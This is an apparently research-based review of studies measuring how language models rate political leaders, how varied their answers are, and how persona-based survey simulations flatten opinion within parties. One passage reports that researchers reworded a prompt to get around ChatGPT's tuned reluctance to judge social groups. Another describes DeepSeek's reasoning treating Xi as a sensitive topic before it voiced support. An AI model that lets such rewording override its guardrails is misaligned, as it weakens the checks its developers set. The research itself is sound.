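Nobody appears to have repeated the Biden approval question on a model released in 2025 or 2026 and published the full distribution of its answers, though such a study may exist. Researchers have instead had newer models rate leaders on survey questions, write about public figures, judge sentences that mention them and respond to their posts. Most of these studies report averages, which can show which way a model leans but not whether it gives one dominant opinion or a spread of views. The newest model tested is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and most of the other models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

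### Approval of 197 leaders

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the test most similar to the 2023 one. They asked eight models 39 questions about each of the leaders of 197 countries as of April 2025, in English and Mandarin. One question is almost the same as Pew's approval question about Biden. The others cover policies, traits such as honesty, feelings about the leader and expectations for the country.

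Each model had to write out its reasoning and then choose one of four options, from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve", with no neutral option. The researchers scored the options −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, and averaged the 39 answers for each leader into one score. The table shows the average scores for authoritarian and democratic leaders, and the share of questions to which each model gave no valid answer.

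| Model | Authoritarian, English | Democratic, English | Authoritarian, Mandarin | Democratic, Mandarin | No valid answer, English | No valid answer, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.7% | 8.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 15.9% | 24.5% |
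| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.3% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Ministral 8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 3.6% | 0.0% |

In English, all eight models rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones, by 0.14 to 0.24, or about 0.2 to 0.36 of one step on the four-point scale. In Mandarin, the gap was smaller for six of the eight because their scores for authoritarian leaders rose more than their scores for democratic leaders. In two of the six, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, scores for democratic leaders did not rise at all.

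These middling scores do not show that the models express disagreement, because the researchers asked each question only once, at temperature zero. A model that approves of a leader on 20 of the questions and disapproves on 19 would score about 0.01 for that leader, even if it gave the same answers every time. The study also compares distributions by Wasserstein distance, but these are distributions of scores over leaders. They show how much a model's ratings differ between leaders, not how much its answer to one question varies.

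The models largely agreed on the highest- and lowest-rated leaders. In English, Min Aung Hlaing of Myanmar was among the five lowest-rated leaders for all eight models, and Mia Mottley of Barbados was among the five highest for seven. Ratings did not always follow regime type. Four models had Volodymyr Zelenskyy in their top five, although the study classifies Ukraine as an electoral autocracy. Xi Jinping was in the top five for DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese models, in both languages.

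Claude's scores are hard to interpret because it often declined to answer. Hedged replies also counted towards the score if they ended in one of the four options. The researchers counted missing answers and used another model to classify 500 of each model's valid replies in each language by whether the reasoning took a position. It classified 73% of Claude's English replies and 33% of its Mandarin ones as direct answers. If those samples are typical, Claude directly answered about half of the English questions and just over a fifth of the Mandarin ones.

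Llama 4 Maverick almost always gave a valid answer, but it hedged in 26% of its English replies and 49% of its Mandarin ones. Counting missing answers would not have revealed this hedging. Grok, Qwen and Ministral hedged in fewer than 3% of their valid replies in either language, so the forced choice distorts their views less.

In the models that refused often, refusals split about evenly between democratic and authoritarian leaders, and the researchers conclude that excluding refusals is unlikely to bias the comparison. But refusals may still affect the ranking of individual leaders, because Claude's lowest and highest scores come from different sets of questions. In English, Claude answered 33 to 39 of the questions about each of its five lowest-rated leaders, but only 16 to 26 about each of its five highest-rated. Narendra Modi of India ranked in the top five based on 16 answers.

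Checking these scores for caricature requires a poll to compare them with. *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs*, a post about the same research, points out that no single survey measures approval of leaders across countries and regimes, but there are better options for the American public. For *Views on Foreign Leaders* (2026), YouGov asked 2,274 US adult citizens in January 2026 whether they had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of world leaders, with each person rating 15 of 25 names. A researcher could ask a model the same question several hundred times and compare the distribution of its answers with the poll's. Asking the model to predict the poll, as *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) did for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, would instead test its knowledge of public opinion.

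### Repeated ratings of six leaders

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring spread in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, because they asked the same questions thousands of times. Over three days in March 2025, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral rated six leaders on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The prompt, given in *Full prompt for favorability* (2025), tells the model to answer as "a political respondent", so these are not quite default answers.

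All four models rated Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron and Zelenskyy above the midpoint on average, and Trump and Vladimir Putin below it. All except DeepSeek also rated Xi below the midpoint. In the appendix *Statistical Tests for Figures* (2025), DeepSeek's ratings of Xi were 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than those of xAI's Grok on all four questions. They were 1.0 to 1.4 points higher than those of OpenAI's model on three questions, with no clear difference on the fourth.

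A developer's home country did not predict the other ratings well. Mistral is a French company, but its model did not rate Macron above the other leaders. Grok rated most leaders lower than OpenAI's model did. On every question, it rated Trump lower by 0.2 to 1.0 points and Biden lower by 0.1 to 0.5 points, so its lower ratings of Trump do not by themselves show a lean against him.

The article reports averages, but its appendix contains enough information to estimate the spread. For two of the models, Chang and colleagues compared ratings in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese using an F statistic. This is the variance between the languages' averages, weighted by the number of answers, divided by the variance of the answers within each language. If there are $K$ languages with $n$ answers each, and $\bar{x}_k$ is the average rating in language $k$, the standard deviation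 within a language is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{n\sum_{k}(\bar{x}_k - \bar{x})^2}{(K-1)\,F}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the overall average. DeepSeek's average rating of Biden was 0.99 points lower in each form of Chinese than in English. With 554 answers divided equally among the three languages and an F of 14,943, $s$ comes to about 0.06. Since the ratings are whole numbers, this would mean that only about one answer in 250 differed by a point from the model's usual answer in that language. The same calculation for the other leaders gives the following estimates.

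| Standard deviation within a language | DeepSeek | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Biden | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Trump | apparently 0 | 0.40 |
| Putin | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Xi | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The entry for DeepSeek and Trump comes from a different table, in which the difference between every pair of languages is 0.00 and the confidence intervals have zero width. This would happen if DeepSeek had given Trump the same rating every time. But the appendix lists an F of 401 for that comparison, and the same figure for three countries, so at least one of the tables contains an error.

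People's views of Biden vary far more than either model's answers did. Ratings of him on the feeling thermometer in Pew's July 2021 survey have a standard deviation of about 1.6 when sorted into five steps, with the middle step containing everyone who answered exactly 50 or did not answer. Relative to that spread, dispersion retention for Biden was about 0.28 for the OpenAI model and 0.04 for DeepSeek. These figures are rough because the poll is older than the models' answers and used a different question, but only an enormous correction would bring DeepSeek's figure near 1.

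DeepSeek's ratings are the clearest sign that a model of this period could have one dominant answer about a politician. Nobody has established that its rating was the most common one in any group, so the ratings do not show a caricature of the American public. Its dominant answer changed with the language. It rated Biden a full point lower in Chinese, and Xi 1.5 points higher in simplified Chinese than in English. Pooling the three languages would produce some spread in the ratings, but most of it would come from the choice of language.

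The OpenAI model's ratings varied more. Their standard deviation was 0.46, which a 70/30 split between two neighbouring ratings would produce. The model may, for example, have alternated between "neutral" and "somewhat favourable" without rating Biden unfavourably. This resembles text-davinci-003's split between two degrees of agreement on the gun question.

Raising the temperature did not add much variation. Chang and colleagues asked each question 100 times at each of five temperatures between 0 and 1. According to *Temperature robustness checks* (2025), none of DeepSeek's ratings of countries varied by more than one point. The researchers consider this convenient because an audit then needs only a few samples. The low variation also bears on whether models reflect the spread of public opinion.

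The estimates are worth checking against the raw answers because the article is inconsistent about its data. It calls the OpenAI model GPT-4o in some places and GPT-4o-mini in others. It lists 19,200 completed surveys, but the appendix's tests of the four models use more than 31,000 responses. It also gives no refusal rate for the ratings.

When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi and explain why, its reasoning before the reply described the topic as highly sensitive and mentioned avoiding commentary on domestic policies. The reply then expressed resolute support for Xi's leadership. Chang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a guardrail, a restriction the developer placed on the model's answers. If they are right, some dominant answers result from deliberate rules about particular people rather than from a general loss of variety in training.

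### Tone in longer texts

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, examined the tone of longer texts because people who ask a chatbot about a politician usually want information rather than a rating from 1 to 5. He had 20 chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, write texts on 290 public figures such as US presidents, senators, journalists and Western heads of government. Each model wrote 15 texts per figure, 4,350 per model, in response to neutral prompts such as a request for the most important facts about the person. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1) towards its subject.

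The chat models tended to write more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right. Six base models leaned the same way, but much less. This would fit the idea that tuning amplifies an existing lean, but Rozado warns that base models often write incoherent text, which can make any lean look weaker than it is.

Rozado reports averages, so his results show which way the models lean on average. He also mentions that tone seemed to vary more towards figures on the right. A model may have written about the same person in different tones, or it may have been positive about some people on the right and negative about others. Only the first kind of variation would resemble public disagreement about a politician. Rozado has published all the texts and labels, so another researcher could tell the two apart by comparing the 15 texts about each figure. Some of the variation would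 still come from differences in the requests and in the temperature, which Rozado chose at random for each text. He gives no refusal rate for this part of the study.

A text can be negative about a politician without being biased, because an accurate account of someone who resigned over a scandal will sound worse than an account of someone who didn't. The people on a list of 290 names differ in many such ways. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, controlled for these differences by keeping the text the same and changing only the name. They took 450 sentences from European news, chosen so that a new name would not make them false or ungrammatical. They inserted each of 1,319 politicians' names and asked seven models whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards the person. Across six languages,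 this produced nearly 25 million answers.

The models rated the same sentences more favourably when they named a politician from the left, centre-left or centre than when they named one from the right or far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and stronger in the large versions of Qwen and Llama 3 than in the small ones. When the researchers replaced real names with invented ones, the answers became more consistent in most cases, which suggests that much of the effect came from what the models associated with the real people.

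Elbouanani and colleagues measure inconsistency by calculating the entropy of the labels each sentence receives across all the names, then averaging over the sentences. The ideal value is zero, because a sentence's tone should not depend on whom it is about. Low entropy therefore means something different here than it does for answers to a poll. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero and collected one label for each combination of name and sentence, so their data cannot show whether a model would judge the same name differently on another attempt.

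The models had to judge how a sentence treated someone, not give their opinion of the person, so the task also measures approval only indirectly. A model might label a neutral sentence about a far-right politician as critical because critical news about such politicians was common in its training text. That error would distort measurements of press bias made with the model, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would say if asked for its view of the politician.

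### Responses to politicians' posts

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to politicians' posts on the social network X. Its benchmark, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, with 100 posts from the ruling side and 100 from the opposition in each country. All the posts are in English or translated into it. The researchers tested seven open models and two from OpenAI, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna.

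For each post, the researchers asked the model five differently worded multiple-choice questions about whether it supported the post's position, opposed it, was neutral or was not sure. They also had it write a reply to the politician and a comment for sharing the post, and another model classified both. They counted a stance only if at least four of the multiple-choice answers agreed, none took the opposite side, and the written responses did not contradict them. They have published results for the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Palestine.

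GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4% of the posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17%. It consistently supported 42% of the Russian opposition's posts and opposed 2%. Most models also favoured the Russian opposition's posts over the ruling party's. Every model supported posts from both sides in Ukraine and both sides in Palestine. Most models favoured posts by Democrats, who were in opposition, over posts by Republicans.

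Two models showed a general tendency to agree more than a partisan leaning. The Israeli model DictaLM never consistently opposed any group's posts, and the European model EuroLLM supported more posts than it opposed for every group. We would expect this pattern if annotators simply prefer polite and positive replies.

The percentages also leave out many posts on which a model showed no consistent support or opposition. For GPT-5.6 Luna, these made up 79% of the ruling party's posts and 56% of the opposition's. In a closer check of Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 cases, the multiple-choice answers, the reply and the comment all agreed in only 714 (36%). Some of the disagreement came from vague posts and mild wording, and some came from errors by the classifying model, which human annotators judged correct on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments.

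Unlike the spread in a poll, this variation came from changes in the prompt, because the models ran at temperature zero. A model could support a post every time under one wording and oppose it every time under another. Osman and colleagues removed such cases before counting. That makes sense if the aim is to find stable positions, but it means that comparing the published stances with public opinion covers only the most one-sided part of the models' behaviour.

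The researchers also compared three base models with their tuned versions, using only the multiple-choice prompts. Tuning increased the share of neutral answers in all three, from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5 14B. Osman and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to be more neutral. If so, tuning can make a model's answers more neutral as well as more approving.

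Reactions to posts are an indirect measure of approval. The researchers examined 90 responses from cases they had deliberately picked because the prompts gave different results. The models judged an action or policy in 83 of these responses and a person, group or country in only seven. Five of the 90 were refusals, all to multiple-choice prompts, but this is not a general refusal rate because of how the cases were picked.

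*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) changes the name attached to a post to test how the politician's identity affects a model's judgement. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b judges posts attributed to the leaders of Spain's three main parties while answering as people at different points on the left–right scale. The study compares its answers with monthly polls from April 2022 to October 2026, in which 175,764 respondents rated all three leaders. Because the polls' 1-to-10 ratings and the effect of a name on a judgement are on different scales, the study compares only the order of the leaders within each political group and the direction of the differences, so it does not compare the spread of views.

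### Voting advice and role models

Models state far fewer explicit opinions in ordinary conversation than on questionnaires. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, a field audit from Princeton found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The other answers could still show a lean through their tone or choice of facts.

The audit also found that when chatbots remembered earlier conversations, the slant of their answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party. The same model may therefore give Democrats and Republicans different default answers. Across all users, this variation might even resemble the public's division. But because it would come from adapting to each user, someone who asked the same question repeatedly from one account would not see it.

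Models can also name politicians when a question does not mention politics. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked their eight models to name role models for 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the names on average were political figures, and a judge model classified 36% of those figures as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45% and 42%. The names included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad, even though the same models gave authoritarian leaders lower approval scores than democratic ones.

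The models may have taken "role model" to mean someone historically important. The researchers tested this for 20 countries by adding a definition of the term as someone worth imitating. In English, the share of political figures who were authoritarian fell from 33% to 19% for DeepSeek, but only from 33% to 31% for GPT-4o. A name on such a list is therefore uncertain evidence that the model approves of that person, and listing the figures a model mentions most often would be a poor substitute for asking whether it approves of them.

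## Do models flatten the differences within political groups?

A model that gives one answer about a politician by default may still give varied answers when it is prompted to answer as different people. Some social scientists and companies already use models this way as cheap substitutes for survey respondents, basing each persona on a real respondent's age, race, education, party and ideology. They can then check whether the simulated Democrats disagree with one another as much as the real ones do.

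A test for flattening has to compare answers within each party, because a simulation can match national opinion while misrepresenting both parties. Suppose 75% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equally large. A model could draw answers in each party's real proportions, or it could give everyone the most likely answer for their party. Both methods would show 50% support overall, but the second would show every Democrat in favor and every Republican opposed.

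| | Real people | Most likely answer | Answers in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among Democrats | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Support among Republicans | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Support overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Individuals predicted correctly | – | 75% | 62.5% |

A model that always gives each party's most likely answer matches the national result, keeps the full spread of opinion across the country and predicts more individuals correctly. But it removes all disagreement within the parties and doubles the distance between them. Flattened parties and exaggerated polarisation can therefore have the same cause, and a researcher who checks only national totals or individual accuracy will miss both.

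### A separate model for each party

*COMMUNITYLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to simulate partisans, used fine-tuning instead of personas. It fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI base model from 2019, on about 4.8 million tweets by Republicans and another copy on the same number by Democrats. Each copy then completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier labelled the completions negative, neutral or positive.

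The researchers compared the average tone with feeling thermometer ratings of 16 people and 14 groups from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters. With the best wording, the two models correctly showed which party felt warmer toward each one 97% of the time. The test was fairly easy, since answering "Democrats" every time would have scored 70%. Simply averaging the tone of the tweets that mentioned each name scored 93%.

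The models did produce some disagreement within each party. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's likeliest next words included "liar" at 3.0%, "joke" at 2.7% and "hero" at 2.1%. But the score used only averages, so it doesn't measure whether the model's mix of views matched that of real Republicans. About two-thirds of the tweets generated with the best wording also appeared word for word in the training data, so much of the variety was copied. Jiang and colleagues had selected users who followed politicians from only one party, which left out many people with mixed loyalties.

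### ChatGPT as 7,530 voters

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested persona prompting on a much larger scale. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the party, ideology, interest in politics and other characteristics of 7,530 people who answered the ANES in 2016 or 2020. The model rated social and political groups on the feeling thermometer about 30 times for each person. The main analysis covers 11 of those groups.

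Across the whole sample, ChatGPT's average rating of every group was within one standard deviation of the human average. This is a loose standard because people's ratings vary widely, but ChatGPT also ranked the groups in much the same order as people did. Its ratings varied less than people's, especially for racial and religious groups.

The errors were larger within the parties. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were similarly extreme. The differences were 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale. They partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged over everyone, so the overall figures looked better.

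The best evidence on spread is the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. The gap averaged about 55 points among real partisans, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and about 60 points among simulated partisans, with a standard deviation of 16.1. ChatGPT's partisans were therefore slightly more hostile on average than real ones and much more alike, with a dispersion retention (simulated standard deviation divided by real) of 0.51. Bisbee and colleagues calculated the spread from one simulated answer per person, so averaging the 30 repetitions did not cause the narrowing.

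This narrowing can lead researchers to survey too few people. A researcher planning a survey from the simulated data would calculate that 33 partisans were enough for a 99% chance of detecting the growth in partisan hostility since 2012, but almost ten times as many are needed based on the real data.

The simulation also distorted the links between people's characteristics and their opinions. The researchers used regression to estimate how each characteristic, such as age or income, related to the ratings with the others held constant. In 48% of cases, the estimate from ChatGPT differed significantly from the human one, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The estimates for ideology were the closest to the human ones. Party had a stronger effect on the simulated answers than on the real ones, and the simulated ratings were almost as accurate when ChatGPT was given only the political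 details.

This study cannot show whether preference tuning caused the narrowing, because it had no base version of ChatGPT for comparison. The paper mentions that RLHF had discouraged the model from judging social groups, so the researchers had to write a prompt that got around this. When they repeated a simpler prompt in July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. They could not tell whether further tuning or new training material caused the change.

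### Newer models

Better models still flatten the differences within parties. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GPT-6.1-Sol with six details about each respondent, including party and ideology. On one of its three surveys, the standard deviation of answers within parties was about 60% of the human figure for Gemma and less than half for GPT. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in real people's.

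GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models on every measure. This may be partly because it answered all the questions for a persona in one reply, which could have made the answers more consistent. Still, the result does not support the hope that more capable models will simulate more varied partisans.

Some narrowing within parties is reasonable. In Ziaei's World Values Survey test, for example, six details allow only a best guess about each person. But a model that guesses this way is unsuitable for showing how much partisans disagree, however good its guesses are.

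In an unfinished draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) found a similar conflict between accuracy and spread. They had about 30 models predict the answers of more than 17,000 Americans to 30 policy questions from 2021. Commercial cloud models predicted 71% of individual answers correctly on average, compared with 67% for small models run on a researcher's own computer.

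The commercial models did worse on polarisation. The researchers placed real and simulated respondents on a single left–right scale based on all their answers. The draft's figures appear to give the percentage by which the simulated distance between the parties exceeded the real one. The median was 262% for the commercial models and 120% for the small ones. GPT-5 mini, at 94%, did better than most. A better model would produce this pattern if it had learned more precisely what each party's typical member thinks and gave that answer for nearly everyone in the party.

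The errors were usually largest for Republicans. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average error in support for a policy was 10 percentage points for the whole sample, 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. Here too, errors for the two parties partly cancelled out in the whole sample.

Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do worse on rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures are mixed. GPT-3.5's average error for this group was 27 points, slightly lower than for Republicans in general. But the model identified the majority's side on only half of the questions, compared with 80% for all Republicans. The data included only 121 Black Republicans.

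A simulation that flattens differences within a group can still be unstable. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 people in 100 different orders, the highest and lowest estimates of support for a policy differed by 6 to 20 points. A single run could therefore exaggerate or understate a party's agreement just because the prompt mentioned age before ideology.

Models can exaggerate polarisation in simulated friendships as well as in opinions. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) had models create social networks among simulated Americans. Some models gave Democrats and Republicans fewer contacts across party lines than people report in surveys. Others mainly underestimated how much contact everyone had with Republicans.

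### Approval of Donald Trump

Models given personas can produce a believable split on a named politician. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared simulated answers with a June 2025 poll of 1,500 US adults by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. In the poll, 42% approved of Trump's performance as president, 55% disapproved and 3% did not know. Given the same people's details, GPT-4o mini produced 39% approval, 60% disapproval and almost no "don't know" answers.

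The answers disagreed far more than in the 2023 study, which found 99% approval of Biden, largely because the prompts gave each person's party and ideology. The disagreement therefore doesn't show how the model answers by default.

The split was also less accurate within groups. The simulation had 85% of Black adults disapproving of Trump, when the actual figure was 70%. Morris does not report the spread within each party, but a shift from 70% to 85% removes much of the disagreement within this group. The simulation did not exaggerate in every respect, since it had too few people who strongly disapproved and too many who somewhat disapproved.

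GPT-4o mini was the best of the OpenAI models tested. Across the models, the average error in estimating the share of people who chose each answer ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points. Adding 50 real respondents and their answers to the prompt as examples raised the best model's error from 4 points to 6.

The prompt was to give the persona's most likely answer, which probably explains some of the missing "don't know" answers. If every kind of person has only a small chance of saying "don't know", a model that follows this instruction perfectly will never give that answer. On a less familiar question about limiting local zoning rules, 29% of real respondents did not know. The simulation again had no "don't know" answers, and it showed 59% in favour of limits, compared with 28% of real respondents.

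Later in 2025, Morris, Leff and Enns tried to improve the simulation in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* by using GPT-5, telling it to reason step by step, and adding each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Although this version had the most information, it was the least accurate on Trump's approval of the four they tested, and it was off by 11.3 points on immigration. The tariff opinions helped the model match individuals but did not correct the totals.

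### Simulated voters in Chile, France and Brazil

Parties are only one way to divide people politically. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used data from 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. Models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families were given the same pairs and told to choose as each of these people would, knowing only the person's age, sex and number on a left–right scale.

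The researchers fitted a map that placed people who made similar choices close together. In their main comparisons, the simulated people's positions had 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the real people's, so their standard deviation was about 6% to 32% as large. The simulated people's positions varied less than the real people's in all 270 repeated fits.

In a further test, the researchers told one Qwen3 model which end of the scale was extreme left and which was extreme right. Without these labels, proposals that real Chilean left-wingers favoured more than right-wingers did tended to appeal more to the simulated right. With the labels, the correlation between the real and simulated divisions rose from −0.44 to 0.41. But the simulated divisions were then about 2.7 times as large as the real ones, and the variance of the positions fell from 6.2% to 1.6% of the human figure. Labelling the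 scale helped the model distinguish left from right, and it treated people on the same side as even more alike.

The effect on variance was less consistent in France and Brazil, where the labels increased it when the proposals appeared in one order but not the other. Swapping the order alone changed between 12% and 31% of the choices in the study's main experiment.

These figures are probably close to a worst case. The main tests ran at temperature zero, so a model would always make the same choice between the same two proposals for any two people with the same three details. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge that such short descriptions limit the variety a model can produce. They also tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the effect may be a different size in the strongest commercial models.

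### Stereotypes in written answers

A multiple-choice answer can be too predictable without being a stereotype in the ordinary sense. *CoMPosT* measures something closer to the ordinary sense in free-text replies. Under its definition, a simulation is a caricature if it meets two conditions:

- Individuation: a reader could tell the persona's replies from those of an unspecified "person" writing on the same topic. The researchers train a classifier to separate the two sets and use its accuracy as the score.
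- Exaggeration: the replies are more about the persona than about the topic. The researchers find the words that distinguish the persona writing about nothing in particular from an unspecified person writing about the topic. They then place each reply on a line between the two, where 0 resembles the topic and 1 resembles the persona.

Individuation alone is harmless, since real conservatives write differently from other people about some subjects. It becomes caricature when the model brings in those differences where they don't belong. In *CoMPosT*'s tests of GPT-4, the conservative persona was among the five most exaggerated of 15, in both online comments and interview answers. Exaggeration was greater on general, uncontroversial topics such as health than on specific ones. A broad topic gives the model little to discuss, so it may fall back on the persona.

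This kind of caricature can occur without a collapsed opinion distribution, and vice versa. A hundred simulated conservatives might all turn a comment about health into a complaint about big government, yet divide realistically over a particular senator. Or they might all approve of the senator in sensible, specific language that never mentions conservatism. *CoMPosT*'s exaggeration score would detect only the first problem, and a poll question about the senator would detect only the second.

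Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared written answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 people, looking for both distortion and lost variety. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and some questions were about political subjects such as immigration. The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. When the researchers sorted the replies into five possible answers, 100 replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three.

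The researchers also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. For some identities, the models' replies were closer to these imitations than to what group members wrote. The researchers attribute this to writers rarely stating their identity, which means that text naming a group may well come from someone outside it. They did not test political parties, but the same could happen there. If much of the text that mentions "Republicans" comes from their opponents, a model told to speak as a Republican may produce an opponent's idea of one.

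Their explanation for the lost variety is less convincing. They blame the usual training objective for rewarding the most likely text, but base training rewards matching the frequencies in the data, and all four models had gone through further training. One of them, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on data without examples of alignment or moralising, and its answers also lacked variety, so such examples cannot be the only cause.

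Raising the temperature did not help much. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, but its replies were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

### What long interviews add

If short descriptions cause much of the flattening, longer ones should reduce it. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. The participants also completed surveys. In the revised version, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material, minus the target questions and close equivalents, to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

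| | Demographic details only | Interview and surveys | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Dispersion retention | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so no simulation could be expected to do much better. Adding the interview and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy and 57% of the gap in spread. It also made the simulations more individual. A simulation given only a person's demographic details agreed more often with one given no personal information (75%) than with the person (61%). With the interview and surveys, it agreed more often with the person.

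*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats a widely cited result from the earlier version of the study, that the interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as participants were at repeating their own answers. By the same measure, the revised version reports 92% for simulations using both interviews and surveys. The baseline for both figures is 75%, the score from always choosing the sample's most common answer.

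The figures for spread cover the whole sample rather than each party. Since the simulated attitudes were still too closely tied to ideology, the spread among people with the same ideology must have been lower than 0.87 suggests. If $D$ is dispersion retention and $r$ is the correlation with ideology, a rough estimate is

$$D_{\text{within}} \approx D\,\sqrt{\frac{1-r_{\text{model}}^2}{1-r_{\text{human}}^2}}$$

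This gives about 0.60 with demographic details and 0.83 with interviews and surveys. These figures are approximate because they use averages over many questions, but they suggest that rich personal information recovers more than half of the disagreement among people of similar politics that short personas lose.

Morris and colleagues were more sceptical about the earlier version, partly because interviews had not clearly improved predictions of personality or of choices in economic games. In the revised results, the correlation between predicted and actual personality scores rose from 0.73 to 0.86, but predictions of the economic choices did not improve.

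A full two-hour interview may not be necessary. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy with interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 20% still held far more information than the single opinion on tariffs that failed to improve the Trump simulation. Accuracy rose to 75.2% when an open model was also fine-tuned on other participants' answers.

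The recovered variety comes from the participants, who had to describe themselves before the model could distinguish between them. To learn how much Republicans disagree about a politician, a researcher would therefore first need to interview a representative sample of Republicans, and could ask them about the politician directly.

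## Do models know the spread of opinion that they do not express?

A model that gives the same answer about a politician every time may still have learned from news reports, polls and social media how public opinion of that politician is divided. One way to find out is to ask it what percentage of the public holds each view. In this section, a model "knows" the spread of opinion if it can describe it accurately when asked.

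A model can describe a distribution in a single reply, for example as 70% A and 30% B, but sampling from it means answering A and B in those proportions across many replies.

### A split stated in the prompt

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the correct 70/30 split in a single call. Over five such targets, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for sampled answers and 0.03 for descriptions.

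The instruction did affect the model's answers. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B 200 times out of 200. When they asked it to split its answers evenly between 1 and 5 and never give 2, 3 or 4, it avoided those numbers but always answered 1. It seems to have treated each distribution as a hint about the best answer.

Seven changes to the prompt did little to help. In one, GPT-4o had to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and, for the 70/30 target, answer A if the number was below 0.70. The procedure is sound, but the numbers the model picked for this target all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so every one led to A.

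Raising the temperature doesn't help either. A gap of 14 nats between the log-probabilities of A and B means odds of about 1.2 million to one in favor of A. Temperature divides the gap, so at the maximum setting of 2 it is still 7 nats. That means odds of about 1,100 to one, and 200 calls would probably produce no B. Asking for the split had widened the gap from 6.5 nats to 14.75.

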